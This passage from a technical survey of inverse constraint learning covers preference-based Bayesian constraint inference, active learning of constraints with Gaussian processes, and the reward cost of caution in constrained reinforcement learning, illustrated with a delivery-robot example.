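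Comparisons can provide evidence about the constraint itself. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, ask people to rank groups of demonstrations, for example by how seriously they break a rule. Let $S$ be a trajectory's average reward per step after subtracting the cost of any violations. The probability that trajectory $i$ ranks above trajectory $j$ is

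$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta S_i-m}}{e^{\beta S_i-m}+e^{\beta S_j}},$$

where the margin $m$ sets how clearly the better group should win. Suppose crossing a courtyard raises $S$ by 1 before any cost, but people rank trips that cross below trips that don't. With $\beta = 1$ and no margin, crossing must lower $S$ by 3.20 for the model to give this ranking a 90% probability. With a margin of 2, it must lower it by 5.20. Larger margins can therefore represent more serious violations.

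The algorithm only scores the recorded trajectories, so it doesn't need to compute a new policy for each possible constraint. Papadimitriou and Brown report that it infers constraints of varying severity more accurately than leading methods. Violations are useful evidence as long as the people ranking the groups recognise them. A wrong reward would still distort the inferred cost.

An observer can also choose which demonstrations to request. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) represents an unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. It samples several possible constraints from this distribution, uses them to choose informative demonstrations to request, and updates the distribution with the results. If some sampled constraints forbid an alley and others allow it, the observer could ask for a delivery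 on which the alley would be the quickest route. The method assumes that demonstrations are locally optimal, so a courier who avoids the alley out of unnecessary caution would still mislead the observer.

### What caution costs

CA-ICRL shows the trade-off most directly. Subramanian and colleagues trained it on 150 demonstrations from the walking robot at confidence levels of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and each increase lowered both the violation rate and the reward. When Xu and Liu gave their agents the true constraint, limiting CVaR usually led to fewer violations than limiting the average cost, but it sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward. That loss of reward comes from the agent's risk aversion, so learning the constraint better wouldn't prevent it.

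Adding constraints can also reduce reward. In Liu and colleagues' highway task, agents that had to infer both a speed limit and a minimum gap earned much less reward than agents that had to infer only one, while their violation rates were about the same.

Subramanian and colleagues found that confidence levels of 70% to 80% gave the best balance in their simulations. The rule used for the gap between cars gives those levels if an overly loose constraint is about 2.3 to 4 times as bad as an overly strict one. The delivery robot risks €50 of damage to gain €1, so it would need a confidence level of about 98%.
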